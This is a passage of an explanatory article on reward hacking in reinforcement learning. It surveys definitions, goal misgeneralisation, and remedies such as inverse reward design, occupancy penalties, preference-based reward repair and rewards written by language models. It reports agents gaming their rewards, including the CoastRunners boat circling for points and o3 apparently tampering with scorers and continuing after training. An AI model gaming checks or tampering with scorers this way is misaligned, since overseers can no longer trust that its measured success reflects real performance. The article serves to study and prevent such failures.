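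Ordinary goals break these conditions. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its average crash risk at or below 1%. Driving fast earns 10 with a 2% risk, and driving slowly earns 5 with a 0.5% risk. Only slow driving meets the limit, so it is preferred. Now suppose a coin toss decides each day whether the taxi stays parked. Driving fast on the other days earns 5 on average with a 1% risk, and driving slowly earns 2.5 with a 0.25% risk. Both now meet the limit and driving fast earns more, so adding the same parked days to both options has reversed the preference. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with this kind of limit do not always fit the reward hypothesis.

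These limits are real, but they explain little about the eight cases. A reward can express finishing a boat race, reaching a place on a bicycle or keeping commutes short. The designers used a different reward because it already existed, because it was easier to learn from, or because they wanted to study a faulty reward. Sportsmanship is the best candidate for a goal that is hard to express as a reward, but even there the immediate difficulty was that nobody could state the rule.

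### Do worst cases predict ordinary training?

The rewards for OpenAI Five and Swift are almost certainly hackable under the strict definition, because neither ranks policies exactly by their chance of winning. Yet both agents beat champions, so the definition cannot distinguish the successes in the table from the failures. Laidlaw and colleagues call it clearly too restrictive.

Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is symmetrical, so a policy with a low score and wonderful results counts against a proxy as much as one with a high score and terrible results. A reward for washing dishes could therefore count as hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do that, so the omission is not a practical concern. The definition also does not account for how large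 the harm is or how likely training is to reach it.

The theorem establishes that a designer cannot get a general guarantee by writing a simpler version of the true reward. Safety has to come from something else, such as the limits of the agent's ability, the layout of the track, rewards that an agent can collect only once, or people who check the behaviour. Some of these protections can fail when the agent gets better or the environment changes.

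### When the reward was right

An agent can also learn the wrong aim even when its reward is correct. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, which in the standard game is always at the far right. Researchers trained an agent on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

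This is called goal misgeneralisation. During training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, and the agent happened to learn the one that is simpler to carry out. In a related game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. They trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful they collected far more than they could use.

We can tell the two problems apart by the score. The boat in the lagoon was earning more points than a racer could, whereas the CoinRun agent loses reward by running past the coin. Rewriting the reward would therefore not have helped in CoinRun. The remedy is to vary the training levels. The more often the researchers moved the coin during training, the less often the agent ignored it. KataGo needed a similar remedy but failed differently, because it was still playing to win when it lost its ring of stones.

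In language models the two problems can occur together. If o3 learned to tamper with scorers because its training tests were faulty, then the reward was wrong during training, and the model kept tampering after training ended. Correcting the tests at that point would not remove what the model had already learned.

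## What designers do to prevent it, and how well it works

No theorem guarantees that a simplified reward is safe in general, so designers have to find and correct faults themselves, mostly by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed practitioners, nearly all of whom had relied on trial and error, and also tested how well this approach works.

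Their test task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and on every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true reward is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

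### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 of these reward functions and ranked the functions by the true reward the agents earned. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had almost no relation to the old one (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Changing the algorithm had similar effects. With one reward function, a neural-network version of Q-learning collected a true reward of 232,055 over 5,000 attempts, while the policy-gradient method A2C collected 107.

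A hand-tuned reward may therefore stop working when somebody upgrades the algorithm.

The researchers then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour each to design a reward for the task. Sixteen submitted a reward whose best policy failed in at least one layout of the grid. Most of the rewards (83%) worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

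The usual mistake was to score how good each situation looked without adding up the scores over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. If the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under this reward never eats. Even on a lucky trip, when the agent walks to the food without getting thirsty (9 × 0.3 = 2.7), eats for ten steps (10) and walks back hungry and thirsty (−9), it gets 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. It gets 0.3 per step by standing at the water and drinking.

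All but one of the participants shaped their rewards, although the available algorithms could learn from the true reward alone.

### Checks that need no training

Comparing a parked car with one that crashes takes only arithmetic, and Knox recommends several other checks of this kind, including one for how much risk a reward function allows. Suppose a finished drive scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. These scores rank the outcomes correctly, but driving scores higher on average than staying parked whenever the car finishes more than five drives in six. If each drive is 10 kilometres, the agent gains by driving even if it crashes about every 60 kilometres. Knox calculates this break-even point for published reward functions and compares it with the crash rates of human drivers, including drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

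Designers also check whether the training code clips rewards. If it clips them to between −1 and 1, a penalty of −1,000,000 for a collision becomes −1, which is only as large as the +1 reward for arriving.

Knox also advises designers to write the reward for the outcome first and keep any shaping reward separate, so that they can plot both during training. If the shaped return rises while the outcome return falls, the agent is over-optimising. Few designers separate the two. Of 19 papers on autonomous driving, 13 used shaping, and none of the eight that Knox and colleagues examined in full kept the shaping reward separate from the outcome reward.

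These checks take little effort, but they find only the faults that somebody thinks to look for. In CoastRunners, comparing the score for finishing the race with the score for circling endlessly in the lagoon would have exposed the fault, but someone would first have had to think of the circling.

### Treating the reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose that an agent should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments where the designer tested it, rather than take the reward literally.

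"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward on maps with only these kinds of ground, but the robot later comes across lava. The designer didn't account for lava when writing the reward, so any value the reward gives it is accidental.

The method considers many possible true rewards and assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that work well in testing:

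probability of writing this proxy, given a true reward ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in testing)

The constant β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the proxy. The test maps contained no lava, so the designer's choice is equally consistent with a true reward that punishes lava and one that favours it. This leaves the robot uncertain about the reward for lava, though it is confident about the reward for grass.

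A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava can still cross it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the target adds 20 to the score and each step subtracts 1. The straight route takes six steps and crosses two lava cells, and the detour takes ten steps. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible values for a lava cell.

| True value of a lava cell | Straight route | Detour |
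|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6 | 10 |
| 0 | 14 | 10 |
| +10 | 34 | 10 |
| **Average** | **14** | **10** |
| **Worst case** | **−6** | **10** |

A robot that maximises the average still drives through the lava. To avoid it, the robot also has to be risk-averse, for example by choosing the route with the best worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists other options, such as comparing each situation with a familiar baseline.

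In small grid worlds, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cautious agent avoided the lava and did much better than an agent that optimised the reward as written. It also handled a case closer to reward hacking, in which one sensor identified some cells as the target and another identified them as grass. The other agent went to these cells, while the cautious agent went to a cell that both sensors identified as the target.

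Because the robot is cautious, it would take the detour and lose four points even if the new ground were harmless gravel. The calculation is also hard to do exactly, because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every proxy the designer could have written, so the researchers use approximations.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that the proxy worked in testing. The results from Hungry Thirsty partly support this assumption, since most rewards worked in the easy layouts and many failed only in the hard ones. But the CoastRunners score failed on the course where the agent trained. An agent that treated that score as good evidence of what its designers wanted would have concluded that they wanted it to circle.

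Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applies similar caution during training. The agent gives less weight to a reward when several estimates of its value, or several simulated human raters, disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. This depends on faulty rewards also being uncertain. After thousands of laps of the lagoon, an agent's estimates of what circling earns would probably agree closely, so they would give it little reason to discount that reward.

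### Staying near a policy that works

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the reference policy visits and for the actions it takes there. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy's. This is much less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. For example, a drone's needless risk-taking would not count as reward hacking if the drone still earned a higher true return than the reference policy.

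The correlation holds only where the reference policy goes, so their remedy penalises the agent for going elsewhere. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

χ² = sum over all s and a of η(s, a)² / η_ref(s, a) − 1

Here η is the new policy's occupancy measure, scaled to sum to 1, and η_ref is the reference policy's. Suppose cars stand still on the ramp 0.1% of the time under the reference policy. If a new policy raises this to 0.2%, χ² is only 0.001, but at 50%, χ² is 0.5²/0.001 + 0.5²/0.999 − 1 = 249. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which developers commonly use when training language models, is only 2.8 in the second case, so it discourages behaviour that is rare under the reference policy much less.

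Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where r is the correlation and both gains are improvements over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. With r = 0.5 and χ² = 249, the proxy would have to rise by more than 13.7 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. The agent therefore trains on the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ². No one can calculate the occupancy measures exactly in a large simulator, so a second neural network learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and its output provides an estimate.

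The table compares this approach with the usual one, which penalises differences between the policies' action probabilities. It gives the median true reward for the best version of each.

| Simulator | Reference policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge | −2,280 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
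| Insulin | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |

Without a penalty, all three agents did far worse than the reference policy. With the occupancy penalty, they achieved 84% of the possible improvement on the merge and 86% with insulin, but only 21% in the epidemic. The best epidemic policy apparently differs a lot from the real lockdown strategies that the reference policy imitates, and the penalty keeps the agent close to those strategies. The epidemic figure comes from a KL version of the penalty, which did slightly better there than the chi-squared version.

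These are best-case results, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer who lacks the true reward can't do that, as Liu and colleagues point out in their 2026 extension of the method. They also found that the second network had received too little training, so the agents still visited some situations that the reference policy never did.

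Their own method trains the agent for the worst case. It considers every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and finds the one that would be worst for the agent's current behaviour. The agent then improves its return under that reward, and the cycle repeats. The worst case has an exact formula:

worst true gain = r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

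Suppose r is 0.5, χ² is 4 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. The earlier formula guarantees only that the true reward has fallen by no more than 1.46 standard deviations. The exact worst case is a fall of 1 standard deviation, so the earlier formula is more pessimistic than necessary.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, the new method had better worst-case returns than the older one and about the same true reward. One version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commute time, and identifies the weights that would hurt the agent most, which can show a designer where the proxy is weak. But this version lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on a feature the designers had left out, and such omissions are common in practice. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose r, and the values they chose ranged from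 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

Both methods limit how original an agent can be. A human expert would hardly ever have played AlphaGo's 37th move, and a strong penalty for departing from human play would have discouraged it.

### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Preference-Based Reward Repair, a 2025 method from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, keeps the hand-written reward and adds a learned correction. An agent trains on the current reward. A person then picks the better attempt from each of several pairs, one by the agent and one by a reference policy. A neural network learns the correction from these choices, and the agent trains again on the corrected reward.

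The method uses a standard model of human choice, in which

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(return of A − return of B))

In the invented highway example, the proxy gave 20 to the attempt where the car merged and 23.75 to the one where it stopped on the ramp. Under the preference model, those scores give only a 2.3% chance that a person would prefer merging. If people do prefer merging, the correction has to reverse the order, either by raising the score for merging or by lowering the score for stopping. The method is designed to favour lowering, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high for some bad behaviour. Subtracting 6 points from the score for stopping raises the predicted chance to 90%. Where the proxy already ranks attempts as the person does, the method is designed to leave its scores unchanged.

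Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this method on the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators and on the tomato-watering board. It matched or beat every alternative, including learning the whole reward from comparisons, and usually needed fewer comparisons. It worked even when the reference policy was a network with random weights, because people could still compare the agent with it.

In these tests, however, a program made the choices instead of people, using the true reward with some randomness. An insulin attempt lasts 5,760 five-minute steps, so a human judge would have to compare two 20-day records of blood sugar and insulin doses. Agents could also still over-optimise the repaired insulin reward, as training on it for longer eventually made the treatment worse. Longer training did not cause this problem with the repaired traffic and epidemic rewards.

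Learning the whole reward from people avoids the mistakes of a written score but introduces others. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a small learned reward model and used a larger one to measure the true score. The true score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.9 with a chi-squared penalty. They did not train a language model directly on the larger reward model because they found that, with enough training, it could be exploited too.

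### Letting a language model write the reward

Language models contain a good deal of knowledge about driving and robots, and they can write reward code much faster than people. Eureka, a system from 2023, has a language model write several reward functions, trains an agent on each, keeps the best function and has the model improve it. Eureka needs a separate measure of success to decide which function is best. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025), in *REvolve*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because a designer who could write a good measure of success could probably write a good reward too. Their own system has people watch pairs of 30-to-40-second videos and choose the better one. It also keeps a population of reward functions and combines parts of different ones, and it produced better agents than Eureka in tests on driving, walking and handling objects.

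Ma and colleagues at Sony AI replaced most of the human judging with a second model. The user only describes the goal, which in their main test was to win races while obeying the rules and being a good sport. The system then runs four rounds of the same steps.

1. **Generating.** A language model, GPT-4o, writes ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of simple parts. If the code fails to run, the model corrects it.
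2. **Filtering.** The system applies each function to pairs of earlier drives and checks how often it agrees with past judgements about which drive was better. It keeps the five functions that agree most.
3. **Training.** Five agents train on these functions, for a fifth of the usual time.
4. **Choosing.** GPT-4.1, which can interpret images, compares every pair of agents using video and driving data. A person then comments on the winner, and the language model uses the comments to write the next ten functions.

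Ma and colleagues then trained an agent for the full time with the final reward. They ran the whole process ten times and also tested two variants, one with a single reward function per round and one without human comments. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
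|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward function per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Matching an expert team's reward in three runs out of ten is impressive, since that team had refined its reward over years. But all the races used one car on one track, against the game's own drivers. No stewards judged the driving and no human champions took part, so the results are weaker evidence about sportsmanship than GT Sophy's public matches.

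The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 past judgements to predict success clearly better than chance, and a run collected at most 40. The weights mattered more than the choice of parts. When the researchers adjusted the weights of other generated functions to match a successful one, their average correlation with it was close to 1. But a very high correlation was again not enough to ensure good behaviour, as an agent trained on one of these adjusted rewards gained places but also collided more.

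### Who checks the judge?

The judging model agreed with human experts on 74% of pairs, while the experts agreed with one another on 79%. When the model had only video, its agreement fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. It therefore relied heavily on the driving data, although people judged from video only.

With an average agreement of 74%, the judge could still make the same kind of mistake consistently. It is a proxy for human opinion, and the system selects rewards based on its judgments. Each run trained only 20 agents before the final one, so a longer search would have more chances to find an agent that the judge overrated. The judge also evaluated only the first lap or the first three minutes of a race, whichever was shorter, and some of GT Sophy's faults had appeared on the last lap.

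The best evidence that this matters comes from the version without human comments, in which models supplied both the comments and the choices. Seven of its ten final agents broke the limits on contact or leaving the course. In the full system, one of the researchers wrote the comments. People also set the limits that exposed the bad agents, so that check did not depend on the judge.

The process also adds about 40 days of machine time to each run. GT Sophy takes about ten days to train, and each of the twenty agents takes a fifth of that, though the five agents in a round can train at the same time.

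### What each remedy needs in advance

| Remedy | What the designer needs | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before training | outcomes that people agree how to rank | none |
| Inverse reward design | a reward that worked where the designer tested it | detours round harmless novelties |
| Occupancy penalty | an acceptable policy and an estimate of the correlation | 14% to 79% of the possible improvement, at the best strength |
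| Reward repair | a judge who can compare whole attempts | little in tests, but it takes people's time |
| Reward written by a language model | a description of the goal and a reliable judge | seven of ten runs did not beat GT Sophy |

The drawbacks of these remedies were measured in different experiments, so they can't be used to rank them. A designer can choose better by considering what each remedy requires. A hospital with years of records from an acceptable insulin controller already has a reference policy, and it can't safely let an agent explore far from it. A games company can easily watch its agents and compare them, as Sony AI's committee did when it chose which policies would race. Early stopping requires a limit on how far the proxy can be from the true reward, which is usually harder to get than a reference policy or a way to compare agents.

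In CoastRunners, an occupancy penalty would have kept the boat out of the lagoon if OpenAI had already had an agent that could race. But the new agent might then have raced only a little better than the existing one.
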